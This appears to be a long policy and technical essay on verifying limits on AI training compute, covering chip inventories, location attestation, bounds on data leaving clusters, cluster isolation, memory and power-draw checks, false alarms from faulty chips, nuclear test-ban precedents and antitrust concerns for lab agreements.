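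Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, record the chips there and install cameras to confirm that none leave.

Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, unless they extract the chip's secret key. They could then put the key in a cheap computer near the server and move the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem.

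The US government also has reason to want such checks, because smugglers have taken restricted chips to China. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reports that neither the administration nor the bills then before Congress settled how the technology would work or what it would cost. A system built to catch smugglers would also help verify a compute limit, but it would cover only American exports. China would have to open its chip factories to inspection before outsiders could count the chips it makes for itself.

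### Finding a site that nobody declared

If chips go missing, the Verifier has to look for them. A large cluster is hard to hide because of the electricity it uses. Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 150,000 would draw about 210 megawatts. Satellites could see the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. But 800 H100s, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, would draw only about 1.1 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement to their six main layers of verification because they are less robust.

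| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that the chips logged but the lab did not declare | Untrusted suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Activity beyond what the declared work should take | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted clusters to check the declarations |
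| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of any violation | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation, through spies, hacking or intercepted messages | Hard for third parties to check |

Taps and power meters only work at sites the Verifier already knows about, so finding unknown sites depends heavily on people reporting them. A hidden cluster is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so that year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20.

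If the labs are under one government, a lab hiding a cluster would have to deceive its chip supplier, electricity company and staff, any of whom could go to a regulator. A state hiding a cluster can order the electricity company to keep quiet and threaten anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from the state, but the 1% in the example could easily be much lower for engineers in a military programme.

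Estimates of what a Verifier could achieve differ, partly because they assume different amounts of access. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think states could eventually become confident in each other's compliance by using six layers of verification that each provide separate evidence. They expect that a determined state could get around the chips and monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress, and they give no date for that. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance sooner. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, given strong political will and physical access, although most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research first. The summary of Plan A estimates that its verification technology would take one to two years. That looks optimistic for equipment that has to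 withstand a hostile state, and verification would have to rely mostly on inspections in the meantime.

### What an inspector can't see

Even after finding all the machines, inspectors still need to know what they are doing. AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controllers noticing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is much less confident in inspectors alone, saying that someone standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

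Both can be right, because AI Frontiers assumes inspectors can access a company's records and staff. An inspector from a rival state would see rows of running servers but could not trust the records.

The simplest way to rule out hidden work is to switch the chips off. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a forum post about verifying a pause in AI development, notes that inspectors could confirm this by visiting the data centres. But a lab under a compute cap will want to keep serving customers, so the Verifier has to rule out a secret run on chips that are busy with legitimate work.

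### Limiting what can leave unexplained

One approach is to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the Prover's machines, even though some hidden work might still take place. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes isolating the machines so that all their traffic passes through a device called an interlock, which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The Verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the Prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.

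How well it predicts the output determines how much secret information the output could carry. If the permitted model gives a token a probability p, the unexplained information in that token is

log₂(1/p) bits.

A token that the model predicts with certainty carries no information. One with a probability of one half carries one bit, because the lab could have used the choice to signal yes or no, and one with a probability of 93% carries about 0.1 bits.

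The paper gives three ways to repeat the computation without exposing the lab's secrets. The Prover could do it inside an enclosure that the Verifier controls, the Verifier could do it inside one that the Prover controls, or the Prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof. The interlock is similar to the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed. It is also at an early stage, and the paper sketches a plan for a prototype.

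The estimate of 0.1 bits per token comes from tests on Qwen3-30B cited by Cankaya and colleagues. The model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a completely free choice of token would carry about 17 bits. When a checker re-ran the model with the same random numbers, less than 0.5% of that capacity, or under 0.1 bits per token, remained available for hidden messages.

Consider a service that sends out a million tokens per second. If the lab controls every reply and uses all of the unexplained information, it can smuggle out

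1,000,000 × 0.1 = 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, per second.

| Hidden result | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit weights | 810 GB | About two years |
| The same model compressed to 4-bit weights | 203 GB | About six months |
| A small update to an existing model | 100 MB | About two hours |
| A page of text | 3 kB | A quarter of a second |

Outright false replies would let the lab hide only a little more data. If the lab replaced one token in 1,000 with secret data, each replaced token would carry 17 bits, but the average would rise by only 0.017 bits per token. The Verifier would also have a good chance of finding a false reply in a sample of a few thousand.

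The two-year figure is reassuring only for a small service. At the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume, 2,000 tokens per chip per second, about 500 chips would produce the million tokens per second. All 16,384 chips of the Llama cluster would produce about 33 million, enough to leak the 810 GB model in 23 days. To make the leak take two years again, the Verifier would have to reduce the unexplained information to about 0.003 bits per token.

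Exact re-running could achieve this, since it leaves no rounding differences to exploit. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest letting the gateway help choose each token. The cluster would send the gateway the scores of about 50 candidates, and the gateway would add just enough noise to mask the rounding differences, then pick one. They estimate that the exchange would add less than 0.02% to the time needed to generate a token. They haven't tested whether it would make the replies worse.

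Even a very low limit would not stop small model updates from leaving the cluster. A lab that already has a copy of a model outside the cluster could secretly fine-tune it inside and send out only the changes. Some fine-tuning methods alter so few numbers that the changes would fit in 100 MB. If the unexplained information fell to 0.003 bits per token on the million-token service, sending the update would still take about three days.

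A lab could also train a secret model, keep it on site to test ideas for better algorithms, and send out only a page of conclusions. No practical limit on outgoing data can prevent this. Cankaya and colleagues identify the combination of hidden work and very short messages as the remaining risk, and say that catching it requires other checks on how the chips are used. Their gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, so a lab could disguise the code and data for a secret run as customer requests.

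The bound still prevents the lab from serving a secret model to customers, because the permitted model would predict the secret model's replies badly. The bound could therefore protect an agreement against a lab that wants to profit from a hidden run, but it offers much less protection against a state that wants the run for its own research.

### Splitting the cluster into isolated parts

A Verifier could make large training runs impossible by preventing chips from working together, rather than by watching what leaves. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, another ICML 2026 paper, builds on the fact that inference can be split among isolated groups of chips, while frontier training can't. One group can answer a customer without data from the others, but during training each group needs the others' results.

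The paper calls this property compartmentalisation and describes protocols for checking whether a data centre's workloads have it. It argues that a data centre could not pass these checks during a frontier training run, even if it used a training algorithm designed to cheat. The lab would not have to reveal confidential information and could keep serving its customers.

Scher and Thiergart propose bandwidth caps, which could limit large runs by isolating groups of chips from each other. If the Llama cluster were 128 separate groups of 128 chips, each group could do about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take one group more than six years. To go faster, the groups would have to combine their results.

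A full set of corrections to a model's 405 billion weights takes up 810 GB at 16 bits each. If each group can send one megabyte per second to the others, sending the set once would take more than nine days. In Meta's run, the chips exchanged corrections about every six seconds.

A cheating lab would exchange results less often and compress them. Exchanging once every 500 steps would require about 270 megabytes per second, and compressing the data a hundredfold would reduce that to 2.7. With 5,000 steps between exchanges, the traffic would fit under the cap. If a frontier model can still learn well under those conditions, the cap would have to be lower, and at some point it would start to interfere with ordinary inference. This is the weakest part of the case for isolation, because it depends on future training algorithms as well as current ones.

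Reinforcement learning may be harder to rule out than pre-training, because much of it is inference, which can be split among separate groups of machines as easily as customer requests can. The groups still need to receive updated weights, but if each update changes only 100 MB of weights, it could be sent over a one-megabyte-per-second link in under two minutes.

Unlike the limit on outgoing data, isolation restricts the secret run itself, so it also works against a lab that would have used the results on site. But it only caps the size of the run each group can do. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be too low to enforce with groups of 128 chips, and a lab could still use the groups for many small experiments that the limit was not meant to cover.

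### Filling the memory

A hidden job needs chip memory as well as processing time. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* mentions memory exhaustion, in which the Verifier fills the spare memory with random data to leave no room for such a job.

The Verifier then has to check that the data stay there. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a timed test for this. The Verifier sends a fresh random number and has the chip hash it together with the stored data. An H100 can read its full 80 GB of memory in about 24 milliseconds. If the lab had moved the data to another machine, fetching them over a network link of 50 GB per second would take at least 1.6 seconds, and the answer would arrive late. The data have to be truly random, since a lab that could regenerate them from a short formula would not need to store them.

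This suits chips that the lab says are idle. On the Llama cluster, the Verifier could fill the chips' memory for the 297 days outside the declared run and test them at unpredictable moments. It works less well on busy chips because a large training run, spread over enough of them, uses little memory on each. The weights, the corrections and the optimiser's running averages for Llama 3.1 405B add up to about 4.9 terabytes, or 300 MB on each of 16,384 chips. To exclude them, the Verifier would have to leave less than 0.4% of each chip's memory free. However, a run in so little memory would also need room for intermediate results and would probably be slow.

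Monfared and colleagues test a chip's free computing capacity in a similar way. The Verifier sends it puzzles, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and measures the average response time. If the agreed rate is two puzzles per second, the average must be half a second or less. A chip that spends half its capacity on a hidden job would take about twice as long to solve each puzzle.

The tests need no trusted hardware, but Monfared and colleagues present them as rough indicators rather than proofs. A lab could pause its hidden job whenever a puzzle arrives. If the puzzles take up 1% of the time, the lab would lose only 1% of its hidden work. To leave no time for hidden work, the Verifier would have to keep the idle chips solving puzzles constantly, which would use about as much electricity as the forbidden training.

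Overwriting the memory could also erase what a hidden job has produced, such as a secretly trained model, which would help with the problem of results used on site. *Memory Wipes*, from Amodo Design, explains why a complete wipe is difficult. The wiping program needs an operating system and drivers to run, so some memory is always left unwiped. Amodo's solution is to start with a stripped-down operating system and install the full one after the wipe.

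The amount of data that escapes wiping on each server would have to be very small, because a lab could preserve an 810 GB model by hiding about 400 MB on each of the Llama cluster's 2,048 servers. The Verifier would also have to wipe or disconnect every disk, including those that hold legitimate models and customer data.

### Measuring the electricity

Computation takes energy, and a meter on the power cable can measure that energy without relying on any chip or software the lab controls. But the meter doesn't show how many operations the energy was used for. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a perfect meter could miss.

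The energy used by one operation depends on the number format and the values being processed. On an Nvidia A100, an operation with 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A lab can cheat by doing its declared work with values that take little energy, claiming that it used values that take more, and using the difference for hidden work. Hidden operations would take the least energy with 8-bit numbers, which took as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

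If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, the spare energy pays for hidden work equal to

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

of that capacity. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip draws for other purposes. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time, 1 − h, although 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case is h = 0.42. The energy then allows 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16 times the chip's capacity, and the time allows 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. In other words, the meter can't exclude more hidden operations than the chip could have done in the whole period with 16-bit numbers.

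This upper bound may be too pessimistic. It assumes the cheat can make every choice in its own favour at once, and the 0.51 figure comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. But Kimpson and colleagues also built a real schedule that used the same energy as an honest one and hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

More information helps the Verifier considerably:

| What the Verifier also knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter can't exclude, as a share of capacity |
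|---|---|
| Only that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| The real energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs as much as the language-model calculations tested | 0.071 |
| That the chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |

Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it. The second row also requires the Verifier to know the chip's clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say no method for determining it is ready to use, but they suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio signal. Without the clock speed, re-running barely improves on the first row.

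They measured individual A100s and do not claim that the results apply to a whole data centre. Even the lowest share, if it held for 16,384 H100s over a year, would allow about 3 × 10^25 hidden operations, three times a cap of 10^25. A meter that only adds up energy is therefore a poor way to enforce a cap on a large cluster.

Changes in a chip's power draw over time reveal more than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current about 200,000 times per second. He trained a detector only on permitted work: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The detector flagged anything that looked different. This avoids a weakness of earlier detectors, which learned from examples of AI training. They recognised ordinary training at least 97% of the time, but one caught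 only 43% of cases of a disguised kind of training it had not seen before.

Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, including running it alongside inference and switching rapidly between the two. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a separate test, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, with a typical delay of three seconds. These results are much better than the energy totals would suggest, because the detector only has to detect that something else is running, not measure how much.

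However, the model had only 168 million weights, and the simulated cheat did not tailor its disguise to this detector, as a state that could copy the equipment would. The Verifier also needs an honest recording of the permitted work, made on the lab's own chips. In one test, mixing 90 seconds of training into a 28-minute recording made the detector completely miss one kind of disguised training, while it still raised no alarms on permitted work. Testing the detector on a known example of ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, because it still detected ordinary training.

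Someone would therefore have to check what the chips were doing while the Verifier made the recording, for example with taps and re-runs. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, the Llama cluster would produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour.

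## Deciding what a failed check means

Suppose the audit room repeats a customer request and gets a different answer from the one in the lab's record. The lab may have falsified the record to hide a training run, but it's also possible that a chip miscalculated or an engineer updated some software without logging the new version. Exact re-running rules out rounding differences, but any of these three causes would produce the same mismatch.

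### How often chips miscalculate

A chip can produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, so a cluster of 16,384 chips might contain 16 faulty ones that the lab may not know about. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated faults in a data-centre GPU and found that only about 1% of the wrong values were special codes, such as "not a number", that monitoring software often looks for.

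A faulty chip can also work correctly most of the time. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes training identical models on healthy servers and on 15 servers that a cloud company supplied after they failed its tests. The healthy servers always produced identical results. Three of the faulty servers made no errors in the first experiment, and on some others the errors came in bursts between long stretches of correct work.

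Figures from large training runs cover only the errors operators noticed. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions in 54 days for Llama 3, and about one event every week or two for Google's Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical problems in a job on about 32,000 of Meta's GPUs. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. Software bugs caused another 48 interruptions.

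At the Llama 3 rate, a 68-day run would have about eight such events. Suppose eight more went unnoticed, each in a different one of the 1,000 segments between the run's checkpoints. An auditor who re-ran 100 randomly chosen segments would have a 57% chance of finding at least one mismatch, even though the lab had done nothing wrong.

### Ten false alarms a year

Now suppose an auditor checks a million customer replies a year, and one honest reply in 100,000 fails because of a hardware or software fault. The rate is only an example, since the published figures count interruptions to training rather than failed audits. It gives

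1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false alarms a year.

A large fraud would still stand out. If 0.1% of the records were false, the auditor would get about 1,000 more alarms. A small fraud is harder to detect. If the innocent failures are independent, an honest lab would have 20 or more alarms in a year only about once in 300 years, so the auditor might treat 20 as evidence of cheating. But a lab whose cheating added an average of ten alarms a year would stay below 20 in almost half of all years.

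Real faults are not independent, as the seven servers at Meta show. One bad server could produce a dozen alarms in an honest lab, so the auditor has to count the alarms and find the cause of each.

Checking fewer records would reduce the number of false alarms. At the same innocent failure rate, a yearly sample of 3,000 would produce one about every 33 years and would still be large enough to detect false records if they made up 0.1% of the total. The million checks make sense only if the Verifier needs to catch much smaller violations.

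### Finding the cause

The two sides should agree on a procedure before the first alarm, when neither knows whom it will favour. It could have four steps, each of which reveals more than the one before:

| Step | What it can settle | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | Whether the audit equipment made the error | Almost nothing new |
| Open more records | Whether the errors follow one server, one software version or one job | How the lab assigns work to its machines |
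| Inspect the hardware | Whether the chip still miscalculates | The equipment and layout of part of the data centre |
| Bring in a neutral party | Whether the lab's explanation fits all the evidence | The disputed records, to that party |

If the check passes the second time, the audit equipment probably made the error. If all three clusters in the audit room contradict the record again, the record is wrong, but the auditor still doesn't know why. The lab could repeat the work on the original chip to look for a fault, but Meta warns that such faults depend on the data, voltage and temperature and may not recur, so a correct result from that chip doesn't prove that the lab lied.

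Opening more records can narrow down the cause. A faulty server would probably spoil unrelated jobs, while a software bug would affect jobs on many servers that used the same version. The pattern of errors may also help. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, about half of the wrong values were zeros, and errors often recurred at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address. However, a cheat could copy these patterns, and the auditor could see them only if the lab had kept the intermediate results or could recreate them.

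Inspectors could use a test described by Salpekar and colleagues, in which Meta runs the same short, deterministic training job on many servers and looks for any whose results differ. They could run it with a public model and public data, so the test itself would not expose the lab's secrets. The lab would have to leave the suspect server sealed instead of repairing it. The inspectors would also need proof that this server did the disputed work, because a cheating lab could keep a few faulty chips in storage and produce one whenever it needed an excuse.

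If the dispute continues, labs under one government can go to its auditor or a court. For the United States and China, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, suggests a jointly governed technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence pointed to a violation. Daley cautions that detecting a forbidden run after the lab has trained and copied the model gives information, "not a warning". Each step therefore needs a deadline. Meta's engineers sometimes needed days to find a fault even with full access to their own machines, and foreign inspectors would probably need longer.

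### A budget for failures

The Verifier could also cause alarms on purpose to leak secrets, by having its cluster in the audit room return wrong verdicts. If it can choose which of a million checks to spoil, one failure conveys about 20 bits of information, and ten failures in a year convey nearly 180.

The parties therefore need the agreed limit on faults that Cankaya proposed, set high enough to allow for innocent ones. If they set the limit at ten a year, an honest lab that averages ten would exceed it in about 40% of years. An honest lab would almost never exceed a limit of 20 by chance, but that limit would also allow about ten failures a year caused by cheating or spying. Once the total passed the limit, the lab might have to accept an inspection, and the Verifier might have to replace its cluster.

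### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. In 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their request to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might agree to two or three.

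Even American officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, as the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records. In July, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow none, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Ten days later the parties agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. But those tests remained legal, and the National Security Archive says the treaty helped both superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground testing routine.

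Daley argues that three and seven were each political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not findings from seismology. He expects the same dispute over AI compute, and thinks better monitoring could make it worse. If a lab reports its compute regularly, a rival may work out the pace of its experiments. The lab's government would then restrict the reports, and opponents of the agreement in the other country would cite the missing information to demand stricter checks. Those checks would expose more secrets, making the first government even more cautious.

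Zero-knowledge proofs could weaken this cycle at its start, and Daley accepts that a well-specified protocol can limit what its messages reveal. A separate proof for each run would still show how often the lab trains, but a single yearly proof covering all declared runs would hide that too.

However, the proofs do not cover hidden machines, so a government worried about them will still ask for inspections. Zero-knowledge methods avoid much of the trade-off in routine checks, but they protect the lab less well in a dispute. If a chip miscalculated, the lab can't prove that the result was correct, and the Verifier learns only that the proof is missing. To show that the cause was innocent, the lab may have to open the record or let inspectors test the chip.

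Daley's cycle isn't inevitable either. The United States cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven in less than three years, although the Soviet Union ended up offering none. Daley suggests that the parties test possible verification systems together before their positions harden, and publish how much uncertainty remains. Scientists did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took them two decades.

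### Zero-knowledge checks of warheads

Nuclear scientists have already tried to apply zero-knowledge methods to arms control. Past agreements between the United States and Russia limited deployed weapons, which each side could tally by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that covered warheads in storage would require inspectors to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning its design. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to do this with neutrons.

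The host country first loads each detector with the negative of the image that a real warhead should produce. For example, if the warhead should add 1,200 counts to one pixel, the host loads 3,800, and the measurement brings the total to 5,000. Every other pixel also ends at about 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank image. The inspector decides at the last moment which detector to use on which object. With two objects and two detectors, a host that had prepared a special detector for a fake would have only a 50% chance of getting the pairing it needed.

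Philippe, Goldston and colleagues carried out the first experimental demonstration. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025), Sweany, Marleau and colleagues tested a related system in 20 laboratory trials and concluded that it would raise alarms often enough to encourage compliance. But they were still working towards approval for use in nuclear facilities, and no treaty has adopted the method.

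*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, identified several reasons for caution. If the warhead is slightly out of position, the image isn't blank and reveals part of the warhead's design. If the measurement stops early, the inspector may see the secret 3,800. Repeating the measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. A digital proof avoids most of these problems, because a lab can easily repeat it and a failed one need not expose the model's weights.

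The method shows only that the objects match a reference warhead, so if the reference is an empty container, other empty containers will pass. Similarly, a proof about a committed model is useful only if the Verifier knows the model is the right one. Marleau and colleagues also point out that a host might fail a test deliberately, as a threat or to keep its rivals uncertain. A government that wanted to appear ahead in AI could do the same, so even a deliberate failure doesn't prove that it broke the limit.

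### When the parties are companies

Two American labs could leave most of these disputes to a common auditor, but their agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, restricts agreements between rivals to reduce output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could count as such an agreement and that existing legal protections only partly cover it. Better verification doesn't remove this risk and might look like a way to enforce a cartel.

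Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the labs weakened their position by calling for a slowdown, when they could have agreed on safety procedures and treated any delay as a consequence.

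The labs have asked for somewhat different things. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. But discussing safety is different from agreeing to cap training. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

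Officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in a personal capacity that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law already allows cooperation on safety. He offered to meet any lab with concerns. The department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan.

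A 2014 statement from both agencies supports sharing technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or release dates. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the blog post *The “Safety” Cartel*. In early October, the labs still had no exemption.

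The labs would probably be safest if the government set the limit by law and appointed the auditor, because they would be following a rule rather than an agreement among themselves. If they act on their own, a common auditor can at least reduce what they share, as long as it tells rivals only whether each lab passed, not the lab's plans or release dates.

Rivals shouldn't see every alarm immediately. With ten innocent alarms a year, they could learn when a lab was having trouble with its hardware, and might accuse it of cheating before anyone had found the cause. The auditor could keep an alarm private while it repeated the check and opened more records, then tell the regulator if it had no explanation after, say, two weeks. Dean and Larsen would have labs publish any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, so rivals would eventually learn of them too.

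Penalties should depend on what the investigation finds. A regulator could fine a lab for a false statement, and should also penalise missing records, because otherwise a cheating lab would do better to destroy the evidence than to explain it. If the labs punished each other for training too much, the arrangement would look even more like a cartel. For rival states, Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. Governments could reverse either if a faulty chip turned out to have caused the failed check.
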